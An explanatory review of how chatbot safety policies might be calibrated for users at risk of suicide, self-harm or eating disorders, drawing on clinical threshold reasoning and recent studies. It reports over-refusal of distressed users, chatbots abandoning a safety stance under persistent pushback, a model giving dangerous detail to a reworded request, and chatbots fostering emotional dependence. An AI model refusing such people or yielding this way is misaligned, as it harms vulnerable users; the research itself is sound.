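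Barmina and colleagues also ran XSTest, a general test that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that only sound unsafe. With the prompt, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 59.0% to 78.5%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the threshold formula, if one in 100 such requests were unsafe, H would have to be about 55 times B for the prompt to be worthwhile. If half were unsafe, H would only have to be slightly more than half of B. The prompt may therefore suit a crisis service better than a general-purpose assistant, and the researchers recommend PsychoSafe for specialised uses.

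The trained model refused only 3.6% of the harmless requests, but it also refused only 17.0% of the unsafe ones, far fewer than before training. The researchers suspect that it treated requests outside its five domains as out of scope. Training by domain therefore risks leaving users less protected than before on topics outside those domains. The study also can't show whether reading the replies would make anyone safer, because a computer graded single replies.

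### Who sets the weights

Critics can object that H and B are value judgements, and that the formula makes them look like measurements. Medical researchers concede the first point. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues note in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* that the values of clinicians and patients determine the threshold for treatment. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for these values to their formula. A patient who minds the harms of a treatment twice as much as another patient should have twice the threshold for accepting it.

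In a clinic, patients can say what matters to them. A chatbot company sets the weights for hundreds of millions of strangers, and some of those most at risk might reject the protection, as a person with anorexia may. The company's own interests may also distort the weights. A death can lead to a lawsuit, while someone who gets a needlessly vague answer usually just leaves, so the company may set B too low in a domain that attracts publicity. In a neglected domain, it may set H too low and could excuse the result by calling it "calibrated".

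Experts can help, but they don't always agree. OpenAI reports that clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Medical guidelines don't always have a firmer basis. Many class a five-year risk of another blood clot above 30% as high, but Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell how anyone had calculated such cut-offs.

A single threshold also implies a ratio of H to B but leaves it unstated, so it doesn't avoid the problem. It does, however, give a company fewer numbers to manipulate. Supporters of domain-calibrated policies can best answer this objection by asking companies to publish their weights and reasons, so that clinicians, patients and critics can dispute specific figures.

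### Deaths and inconvenience on one scale

Any threshold above zero treats some number of annoyed users as equal to a death, which some people find offensive. But a threshold of zero would require a chatbot to restrict its answer whenever there was any chance that the person was in danger. That would rule out most conversations about medicines, bridges or kitchen knives. Supporters of a single strict rule don't propose this, so they too accept that enough inconvenience can outweigh a death.

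The comparison is also less stark than it sounds. H is the harm prevented on average across everyone at risk, most of whom would not die because of one answer. Besides annoyance, B covers the person who doesn't recognise an overdose and the one who stops confiding in anyone after a cold reply. Both H and B can include deaths, as they do with anticoagulants.

Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but a rough ratio may be enough. If H is between 50 and 500 times B, the threshold lies between about 2% and 0.2%. A chatbot probably can't estimate risk finely enough to tell those two figures apart, but both are well below 20%. If experts can't agree even roughly on the ratio, the formula is little help, and a company might reasonably use a simple cautious rule instead.

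### More than two responses

The formula compares two options. A chatbot has many, but the formula still works if the company compares them in pairs. In this invented example, a user asks for a calorie target, and the numbers represent the harm each response does.

| Response | If the person is at risk | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 100 | 0 |
| Answer without figures | 10 | 1 |
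| Refusal to discuss the subject | 5 | 10 |

If the chatbot could only answer in full or refuse, it should refuse once the probability of risk passed about 10%. If it could also give a partial answer that leaves out figures, it should start doing so at about 1% and refuse only above 64%. Partial answers let the chatbot be cautious early with little downside, and they remove most of the reasons to refuse. If a refusal did the person at risk more harm than the partial answer, say 15 instead of 5, the chatbot should never refuse. Disputes about whether a threshold is too strict can therefore be disputes about which responses a company has made available.

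Doctors can also find out more before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can order a test. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between the two, the doctor should test first, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks, and on the treatment.

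A chatbot's equivalent of a test is a question, such as why the person wants to know. The question is worth asking only if some possible reply would change what the chatbot does next. It carries little physical risk, but it can feel intrusive, and it is unreliable when the person has a reason to hide the answer. The less a company can trust the replies, the narrower the range of probabilities in which its chatbot should ask.

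## The case for judging the person and the request instead of the topic

The threshold formula depends only on the probability that a person is at serious risk, the harm a restriction would prevent and the harm it would do, not on the topic. Supporters of a person-calibrated policy think a chatbot should estimate these from who is asking and what they want, using the same rules whether the conversation is about suicide, food, drugs or loneliness.

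### Topic as a proxy

Supporters of this approach consider the topic a poor proxy for danger. A bereaved father who asks why people kill themselves is talking about suicide, and so is someone who has chosen a date to die. Someone in danger may also raise a subject that isn't on any list of sensitive topics, such as finding a new home for a dog.

Proponents of this approach would have the chatbot consider how severe the person's problem seems, what they say they intend to do, how old they are, and what the requested information would enable. A 14-year-old who asks about fasting or alcohol would get a more cautious answer than a 45-year-old. On every topic, the chatbot would withhold details that make a dangerous act easier and urge anyone who describes a plan or an emergency to get help immediately.

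A chatbot has to guess at all this, so the topic is useful evidence, though it would add nothing if the chatbot could observe everything perfectly. To use invented figures, suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of people at serious risk and 10% of everyone else. On a topic where 2% of users are at risk, someone who shows the sign has a 14% chance of being one of them. On a topic where only 0.1% are, the chance is 0.8%. A system that applies the same rules everywhere may therefore still need to consider the topic when it estimates the risk.

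### Safe completion

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to take into account what an answer would enable, which is part of this position. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method.

Earlier models learned to comply fully with requests that seemed innocent and to refuse those that seemed malicious. But rewording a request can change its apparent intent without changing the information it seeks. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details in response to a neutrally worded question about how to ignite fireworks material from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

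Safe completion changes two stages of a model's training. Every training prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit behaviour or privacy, with a written policy on which answers are unsafe. In the first stage, a reasoning model reads the prompt and the policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model filters out the unsafe answers, and the model in training learns to produce the remaining ones from the prompt alone. It can answer directly, answer in general terms without operational detail, or refuse, giving a reason and suggesting alternatives.

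In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering safer alternatives or refusing with a clear explanation. These invented scores show the effect for a request that is dangerous to answer in full.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
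|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General answer without the dangerous detail | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Refusal training rewards the model for refusing when it should, so a bare refusal would score well. Under the approach described here, a bare refusal gets little reward, and the model learns to look for the most useful answer that is still safe.

The researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in this respect and tested them on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more than a point more helpful on a four-point scale. In a separate comparison on illicit behaviour, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policies rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% of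 the other version's. They found it more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

Those tests covered illicit behaviour, sexual content, hate speech and private data, but not self-harm or eating disorders. Success on the tested topics doesn't guarantee success on the other two. A grader can recognise weapon-making instructions from the text alone, but has to know something about the reader to judge whether a calorie target is dangerous.

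Safe completion still takes topic and intent into account. Each category keeps its own policy, so a company can combine the method with thresholds set for each domain. Under the policy on illicit behaviour, the model should politely disengage once a user clearly states an intention to do harm, even if the information is otherwise allowed. That may suit a user who announces an attack, but it would mean refusing to engage with one who announces a suicide plan.

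Later work has developed the idea in different ways. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but steers the response towards explanations and constructive alternatives. OpenAI now uses the safe completion rate as its main safety score, although this measures only whether the model's answers and actions stayed within policy. The company tests separately for needless refusals and reports that GPT-6 Astra adds fewer unnecessary or judgmental caveats than earlier models.

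OpenAI also tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole exchange can reveal a danger that single messages typically don't. Astra improved significantly on these tests. The company has also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests with both legitimate and harmful uses when the user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. This rule depends on the person, though it seems aimed at misuse rather than distress.

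### Telling a chatbot that the user is a teenager

Age is perhaps the simplest personal fact to base different treatment on, because it matters in every domain and doesn't change from one message to the next. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference it makes when a chatbot knows the user's age.

Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. In some versions, the teenager disclosed less, turned down help or argued with the chatbot's limits. One AI model played the teenager, and another graded 18 chatbots against 22 safety criteria. The researchers tested the chatbots without a system prompt and again with one that gave the user's age as 13 to 17. That prompt also told the chatbots to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, and avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence. This produced 32,555 conversations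 of up to 20 exchanges each.

| Failure rate | Without prompt | With prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Response to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

These rates are high partly because a chatbot that failed a criterion in any version of a scenario was counted as failing it. In matched conversations where the teenager accepted help, the failure rate was 19.9% without the prompt and 12.7% with it. When the teenager declined help, the rate rose to 23.7% without the prompt but only to 12.9% with it.

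The prompt improved every chatbot, mostly by reducing behaviour it explicitly discouraged. It did little to help them detect a danger that the teenager only hinted at. In the formula's terms, knowing that someone is 14 may justify a lower threshold, but the chatbot still has to estimate how likely this 14-year-old is to be suicidal. Even with the prompt, chatbots broke the rule against diagnosing mental health conditions 60% of the time. On emotional dependence, many replies moved only from failing the criterion to partly meeting it, and about 18% met it in full, up from 4%.

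Chatbots often failed even when they noticed the danger. Nine chatbots saved the reasoning they produced before replying. When this reasoning missed a risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it noted the risk but didn't plan everything the criterion required, 58% failed. When it planned everything required, 14% failed. A policy calibrated to the person therefore needs clear instructions for responding to a risk, as well as a good way to detect it.

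### The same reply to different people

Vulnerability is another reason to treat people differently, because a reply that helps one person can harm another. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks whether something is contaminated. Reassurance brings relief, but the relief encourages the person to ask again, which keeps the compulsion going. Enthusiasm about an ambitious plan can also do harm if the person is manic and barely sleeping.

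*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (2026), the journal version of this work in *Nature Medicine*, simulated users with five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. It combined each with six aims, such as seeking reassurance, emotional dependence or help with a risky action. Each combination was tested three times on each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. An AI judge scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was.

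Scores were worst for simulated users with psychosis or mania, intermediate for those with depression or insecure attachment, and best for those with OCD. The chatbots showed significantly less concerning behaviour with psychologically healthy simulated users who had the same six aims. The user's aim also mattered, since conversations with OCD users were generally among the safer ones except when the user sought dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky plan.

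This supports the claim that a chatbot can't judge a reply without considering who will read it. But a company could write separate rules for psychosis and OCD, as supporters of a domain-calibrated policy want. The finding that the user's aim changes the risk within either condition is better evidence for the person-calibrated position.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results complicate both arguments. It averaged 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concerning behaviour, and its scores varied little between users. A chatbot can evidently be safe with all these groups, at least in simulation. But the scores don't show whether the model adapted to each user or was cautious with everyone, including people who needed no caution.

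The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, as the University of Oxford points out. Companies have since replaced many of the models tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues designed the audit to compare chatbots, not to predict which individuals are at risk. A policy calibrated to the person has to make that prediction in live conversations, without being told the user's diagnosis.

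### What a chatbot can know about a person

A psychiatrist can see that a patient has lost weight, read their records and, with permission, speak to their family. A chatbot usually has only what the person types, and two people in very different states can type the same sentence. Many clinicians doubt that sorting people by risk works well even in person.

People also conceal their reasons for asking. Safe completion offers some protection, because a false reason gains the user nothing if the answer leaves out the dangerous detail anyway. But a nurse with a good reason doesn't get the detail either, and if the chatbot makes an exception for nurses, anyone can claim to be one.

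Persistence may be a bigger problem than concealment. On five criteria that Mock and colleagues examined, failure rates changed more when teenagers declined help or challenged a limit than when they disclosed less. Without the teen prompt, pushing back raised failure rates by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse and 11.8 on mental health diagnosis. In one conversation, a simulated 16-year-old described nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them and asked whether this was post-traumatic stress disorder. Claude Sonnet 5.5 first replied that it couldn't diagnose anyone, but after the teenager complained several times about not getting a straight answer, it said the disorder was likely.

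A company could let what users say about themselves make the chatbot more cautious but never less. People have little reason to invent an eating disorder and may well deny a real one, so admissions deserve more trust than denials. But someone who admits to an eating disorder would then get more restricted answers than someone who hides it, and users might learn to say less.

Judging the person also means drawing conclusions about private matters. A topic rule needs only the current message, but a system that judges the person may have to infer their age and state of mind, which it can do better if it remembers earlier conversations. OpenAI's "safety context" safeguard combines warning signs from separate chats. This could catch a danger that no single chat reveals, but it could also let a bad week affect how the chatbot treats someone after they have recovered. The SAFE-Teen results didn't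 depend on inferring age, because the prompt stated it. A real system that mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult would lose that advantage, whatever rules the company has written for minors.

Finally, some requests are too dangerous to grant however safe the person seems. Suppose that giving suicide instructions to a suicidal person does 9,999 times as much harm as withholding them from someone who isn't suicidal. A chatbot should then refuse if the chance that the person is suicidal is above 0.01%, and nothing a stranger types could show that their risk is lower than that. Supporters of a person-calibrated policy can accept a firm ban here, because it is based on what the information would enable. The ban would cover those instructions but not the bereaved father's question. Their approach is harder to apply to loneliness, since a conversation that deepens someone's dependence may contain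 no request that a chatbot should refuse.

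## Suicide and self-harm

Psychiatric clinicians have long sorted suicidal patients into levels of risk, but these levels predict suicide poorly, and health authorities in England now tell clinicians to stop using them to decide who gets care. The levels are therefore a weak model for a company that wants its chatbot to respond in proportion to danger.

### How clinicians grade risk

Clinicians worried about a patient usually ask about five things. Ideation is thinking about being dead or killing oneself. A plan is a decision about how, when or where. Intent is how strongly the person means to act. Means are the things the person could use, and clinicians ask whether they are within reach. History covers earlier suicide attempts and self-harm, which Saltz and Leibowicz call the most reliable indicators of future risk. Most AI systems have no access to this history.

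The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale sorts some of these answers into five levels. At level 1, a person wishes to be dead or not to wake up. At level 2, they have general thoughts of killing themselves, and at level 3, they have thought about a method but don't intend to act. At level 4, they have some intention to act, and at level 5, they also have a specific plan.

These levels describe a person's present state. Many services combine a patient's answers with other facts, such as a diagnosis or a recent loss, to label the patient as low, medium or high risk. Staff use the label to help decide what treatment to offer and when the patient goes home. This practice, known as risk stratification, makes sense only if the label predicts what the patient will do.

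### Why the predictions fail

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined the results of 365 studies from the previous 50 years. No category of risk factor predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths much better than chance, and prediction had not improved over those 50 years. But few of the studies used several factors together, as a clinician would.

In *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (2016), Large, Kaneson and colleagues examined 37 studies that combined risk factors to classify patients as high-risk or lower-risk. Over an average of about five years, 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. The labels therefore contained some information, but about 95% of high-risk patients did not die by suicide. Only 56% of the patients who died by suicide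 had been labelled high-risk (the sensitivity), and 79% of the remaining patients had been labelled lower-risk (the specificity).

Computer models have not solved the problem of predicting suicide. In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), Belsher and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of statistical models and concluded that the models' accuracy in predicting a future suicide was "near zero", as quoted in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*. In most of the models, no more than one in 100 people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so, according to *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025), Spittal, Guo and colleagues found that the newer algorithms tested in 53 studies did no better than traditional scales.

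Suicide is hard to predict mainly because it is rare. Spittal and colleagues considered a hypothetical algorithm that flagged people who would go on to die by suicide at ten times the rate of everyone else. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, only 0.1% of the people it flagged would die by suicide within the year. Among people who had recently left hospital after treatment for self-harm, 17% of those flagged would.

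Predicting over a shorter period makes the problem worse, because fewer people die in a day than in a year. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) applied the sensitivity and specificity from Large and colleagues to death rates among patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals, who are at unusually high risk.

| Period after discharge | False alarms for each correct prediction of suicide |
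|---|---|
| 1 year | about 77 |
| 3 months | about 135 |
| 1 month | about 220 |
| 1 week | about 660 |
| 1 day | about 4,600 |

These figures are modelled, and the one for a single day is only rough. But the relevant period for a chatbot talking to someone in distress is the next few hours, and prediction is worst over that period. Prediction is also harder because more than half of suicidal people tell nobody, and 11% to 17% of people who have attempted suicide report having had no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand.

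NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, responded to such evidence in its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NG225. It tells staff not to use risk scales or low, medium and high categories to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. In 2025 NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* called the continued use of such categories "unacceptable". Five people in contact with mental health services die by suicide in the UK each day, and staff had rated four of them as low or no risk at their last contact.

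That last figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. If staff rated a hypothetical 95% of all patients as low or no risk, the remaining 5% would account for 20% of the deaths. Their risk would be nearly five times as high as the others', so the ratings would be informative. The better objection is that patients with a low rating tend to get less help, although many of the deaths occur among them.

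Some health bodies still sort patients by risk. Spittal and colleagues note that the US Joint Commission recommends screening everyone over 12 in behavioural health services for suicidal thoughts. This screening can find people who need a conversation now, even if it can't predict which of them will die by suicide.

### What clinicians do instead

NHS England wants clinicians to work out with each patient what is making it hard to stay safe, what makes it worse and what helps. In its example, a man whose business has failed is more likely to act on suicidal impulses when he drinks or feels like a burden, and less likely when he exercises or sees his brother. The clinician and patient can use this account, called a formulation, to see what to change.

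It leads to a safety plan, which the two write together. The plan lists the patient's warning signs, ways of coping alone, and people or places that offer distraction. It then names friends or relatives to ask for help and professionals to contact, and explains how to make the patient's surroundings safer, including by reducing access to means. Teismann and colleagues report that brief safety planning can reduce repeat attempts, even when emergency departments provide it.

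Clinicians still give some patients more care than others. Teismann and colleagues recommend matching the intensity of treatment to the severity of a patient's current thoughts and behaviour. They compare this to chest pain, which doctors take more or less seriously depending on the symptoms, without predicting who will die. Coercion needs a separate justification, which is that the patient can no longer make their own decisions. One Australian service replaced risk categories with a combined assessment of needs and severity, and repeat visits after suicide attempts fell by 35%, though other changes may have contributed.

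Teismann and colleagues concede that most severely suicidal patients will not die in the near future, and that some who die will have seemed less severely suicidal. Basing care on severity does less damage when it is wrong, provided that every patient gets at least basic care.

### What this means for chatbots

Leading guidelines reject the clinical practice of sorting people into low, medium and high risk, so a company can't cite it to defend a graded policy. A chatbot also has less information than the clinicians who failed at this sorting.

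The threshold formula still works if the company defines p as the probability that the user is having suicidal thoughts now. The chatbot has evidence of this in what the user writes, and it can ask. Some users will lie, but they at least know whether they are having such thoughts. The formula doesn't work if p is the probability that the user will die by suicide, because nobody can estimate that well enough to treat two users very differently.

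The harm of a false alarm also depends on the response it triggers. With 77 false alarms for each correct one, a response is worthwhile if H is more than 77 times B. A gentle question about safety could meet that condition. Detaining 78 people in hospital to protect one of them would be much harder to justify.

These findings are the strongest evidence against the part of a person-calibrated policy that would relax safeguards for users who seem safe. A calm adult who mentions no earlier attempts may still be in danger, so a low estimate of risk is a poor reason to provide information about means. The policy can still increase support when someone describes a plan, because that person has already disclosed a danger. Rating requests is also different from rating people, since the clinicians who graded suicide questions for Stamatis and colleagues could judge what an answer would enable without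 predicting what any particular reader would do.

A chatbot also cannot simply copy formulation, the approach that replaced stratification, because a formulation depends on trust and knowledge of the person's life, and the clinician reviews it over time. NHS England expects clinicians to contact emergency services or relatives when necessary. A chatbot can help someone think through the steps of a safety plan, but Saltz and Leibowicz point out that giving them a helpline number is not the same thing.

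### Withholding means without withdrawing

Reducing access to means is one of the few measures that clinicians can recommend without first deciding who is at high risk. NICE tells staff to find out what a person used to harm themselves and, if it is still within reach, to discuss removing it. Teismann and colleagues consider advice on restricting means the minimum when there isn't time for a full safety plan.

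According to NHS England, suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and many people who act on them had no plan to do so a short time earlier. An obstacle can therefore give the impulse time to pass.

These recommendations concern physical objects and places, so applying them to information is an inference. Someone can search elsewhere, which reduces H, but even a short delay may help, and most other users lose little when a chatbot leaves out details of methods. Refusing to provide those details is therefore easy to justify. The refusal should be narrow, because NICE wants people who self-harm to know how to deal with injuries, manage scars and recognise when to seek help, and a chatbot that withheld this information would make self-harm more dangerous.

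How a chatbot withholds information may matter too. NICE tells staff to negotiate removing the means of self-harm, and Teismann and colleagues warn that imposing it can damage the relationship that care depends on. A chatbot can't negotiate over whether to provide dangerous details, but it can explain why it won't provide them and ask what has been happening.

Refusing to engage has much less support. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that asking about suicide doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. Fear that talking about suicide encourages it might be one reason for refusing. The paper also cites a review of nearly 50 years of trials in which treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. Many suicidal patients want to discuss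 their thoughts in detail, and someone who confides in a chatbot to avoid stigma may feel judged if it won't discuss those thoughts.

This evidence comes mostly from care given by people. It undermines the case for avoiding the subject but doesn't prove that talking to a chatbot protects anyone, and the Raines allege in their lawsuit that long conversations with ChatGPT did harm. Whether a chatbot should stay in the conversation therefore depends partly on what it would say.

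### What triggers a refusal inside a model

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models roughly 3,250 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. People who write such posts are typically expressing distress, not asking for instructions, so there is usually nothing dangerous to withhold. A separate model checked each reply for refusals and for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving inaccurate information or agreeing with a harmful belief.

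Only a few models refused often. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of posts, depending on their source, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% to 19%. Faulty replies were much more widespread. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, the share of replies with at least one fault ranged from 18% to 64% across models.

The researchers then looked for the cause of the refusals. They compared the models' internal activity on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, leaving out any about suicide, and identified a pattern that distinguished the two. In Phi-4-mini and Llama, the same pattern predicted fairly well which distressed people the model would turn away. Suppressing it sharply reduced those refusals, so it was a cause and not just a by-product. The two models appear to reject some disclosures of suicidal thoughts through the same mechanism that they use to reject harmful requests.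 (This doesn't prove that they mistake one for the other.)

But removing the refusals did not make the replies safe. The table shows Llama's results on 388 Reddit posts, chosen to include every post the model had originally refused.

| Condition | Refused | Named the suicide or self-harm risk | Had at least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 34.0% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| Refusal pattern suppressed | 0.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% |
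| Post labelled and clinicians' protocol added | 0.5% | 100% | 2.8% |

The protocol explained how to acknowledge what the person had disclosed, check their immediate safety and direct them to support. As in SAFE-Teen, identifying a danger did not ensure a good response. Across all the Reddit posts, labelling alone, which marked posts as suicidal, cut Llama's refusals from 12.9% to 1.2% but raised its share of faulty replies from 55.5% to 71.8%. The protocol alone reduced faults in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

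The clinicians' protocol has three levels of concern. The person gets support at every level and only its content changes, so the levels are less like stratification than they may appear. Models also did almost as well without being told which level applied.

The results may not hold for leading chatbots, since most of the models were small and each responded to a single post. The protocol may also have raised their scores from an automated grader without making their replies more helpful to a suicidal person. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether anyone would feel supported or seek help.

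### Fewer invitations as risk accumulates

A chatbot can also withdraw gradually, without refusing anything. Judd and colleagues asked 43 US mental health clinicians and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In each of seven messages, the client disclosed one more risk factor, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The five clients disclosed these in different orders. The participants then judged whether each of the 829 replies acknowledged the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek help, named a specific source of help and invited further discussion.

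Nearly all of the model's replies showed empathy and encouraged clients to seek support, but only 14% invited them to continue. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When the last of seven messages disclosed past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance when the same disclosure came at the start.

Over the same seven messages, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk, so it was not simply failing to detect the danger as the conversation went on. A person who kept confiding in it would have seen it acknowledge the seriousness of their situation more often but give fewer signs that they could keep talking.

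The study design can't show that the disclosures made the model invite less discussion, because the number of risk factors rose with the length of the conversation. The model might do the same late in any conversation, whatever the topic. Judd and colleagues also tested only one model, and leaving out an invitation is much milder than refusing to talk. Still, a test that counted only refusals or helpline numbers would have missed the change.

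### When the user declines help

Many people refuse the help a chatbot suggests. Some fear that calling a helpline will bring the police or lead to involuntary hospital admission, as Saltz and Leibowicz explain. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how 17 chatbots from eight companies respond to such refusals, using 2,550 scripted conversations.

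Each conversation opened with a statement, adapted from the Columbia scale, that expressed a passive wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

Every chatbot recommended outside help, almost always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first. In all five comparisons between two versions of the same chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

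A chatbot can stop repeating a referral and still ask about the user's safety. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Gemini 3.7 Flash did almost the opposite, and it asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies after the subject changed. A chatbot can also do both, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did when it kept recommending help through about eight refusals and asked about safety in 91% of its replies after the subject changed.

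A chatbot that repeats a helpline number ten times may leave the person feeling that it won't listen, but if it stops mentioning other help, it may come to replace that help. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could encourage emotional reliance.

A better response might be to ask why the person doesn't want help. Members of the public who train to support someone in a suicidal crisis learn to persuade the person to accept help, partly by addressing whatever stands in the way. The chatbots asked about such barriers in only 2% of the replies that urged the user to seek help.

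Chatbots kept recommending help through only 1.26 more refusals when the user intended to act than when they passively wished to be dead, a surprisingly small difference. After the change of subject, however, the odds that a chatbot would recommend help again were ten times as high for users who intended to act. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without system prompts, which may matter a great deal, since Claude did much better with its system prompt in Anthropic's tests. Nobody has yet established how persistent a chatbot should be.

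### Separate thresholds for separate responses

One threshold for the whole domain would be a mistake, because paying attention, withholding information and ending a conversation have very different costs.

A chatbot should pay attention to even slight signs that someone may be at risk, including in conversations that began with dieting or drugs. If someone sounds hopeless, it can ask directly whether they are thinking about suicide, and it can return to the question if the subject changes. An unnecessary question may annoy some people but is unlikely to endanger them.

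Chatbots should also need little reason to withhold details about methods of suicide or self-harm, even when the person seems calm. The evidence here favours a firm rule over judging each individual, as long as people can still discuss grief, prevention or their own suicidal thoughts.

The threshold for ending the conversation should be very high. Ending it probably does more harm than good for most people in crisis (a negative H), so greater certainty that someone is suicidal makes leaving less defensible. An exception might be a conversation in which the chatbot's own replies are deepening someone's despair and the company can't correct them. Even then, the person needs another source of help. Clinicians use a "warm handoff", connecting a patient directly to the next person who will help. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no major AI company that connected suicidal users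 directly to human support instead of referring them to outside services.

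## Eating disorders

Someone with an eating disorder may sincerely believe they are just being disciplined, whereas someone with suicidal thoughts usually knows they have them, even if they hide them. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people can experience restriction or compulsive exercise as part of who they are instead of as symptoms. They may then ask a chatbot for help losing weight and see nothing wrong with the goal.

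Others know that something is wrong but conceal it. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Medical Emergencies in Eating Disorders* (2022) notes that some patients are deeply ashamed, deny the illness, or are terrified of what will happen if they talk about it. Many have no diagnosis to mention, because only a minority seek help from qualified professionals, according to *The Unmet Treatment Need for Eating Disorders* by Ali, Radunz and colleagues.

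It is hard to write a safety rule for eating disorders. A request for a suicide method is alarming whoever sends it, but people often ask chatbots for light meals and exercise plans. A rule for every conversation about food would mostly affect people who are well, while a rule limited to users who show signs of an eating disorder could miss those in most danger, because they may not show any.

### Tessa

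In 2023, a chatbot called Tessa showed how ordinary advice can harm patients. Researchers had designed it to help prevent eating disorders in adult women at risk. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes it as rule-based, meaning it followed scripts written in advance. Tessa had worked in a controlled trial, according to *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, a study of a similar chatbot.

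The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) then decided to close its telephone helpline and pointed people to Tessa. At the end of May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had advised her to lose weight, count calories and eat a set amount less each day. She told followers that everything Tessa suggested had contributed to her illness. BBC News reported that other users had posted screenshots of Tessa still recommending diets after they disclosed an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline within days.

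NEDA's chief executive told TheWrap that the company running Tessa had agreed to deliver a fixed programme with no generated replies. WYSU (2023), a US public radio station, attributed the weight-loss advice to AI features added after the original design. The scripted version had faults too. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* recounts that when one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, Tessa told them to keep recognising their great qualities.

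Counting calories and eating somewhat less is standard weight-loss advice for the general public. But Tessa's users came to it through an eating disorder charity, so there was a high chance that any one of them was ill. Most people who ask a general-purpose chatbot about food are well, and the chatbot has to identify the few who aren't.

### Mortality

Missing an eating disorder can be fatal. *All-cause and cause-specific mortality risk in individuals with eating disorders* (2026) combined 83 studies covering about 308,000 patients. Their overall death rate was 4.9 times that of the general population, and their suicide rate was 8.5 times as high. For patients with anorexia, the overall death rate was 5.5 times as high and the suicide rate 9.9 times. People with binge eating disorder showed no significant increase in overall mortality.

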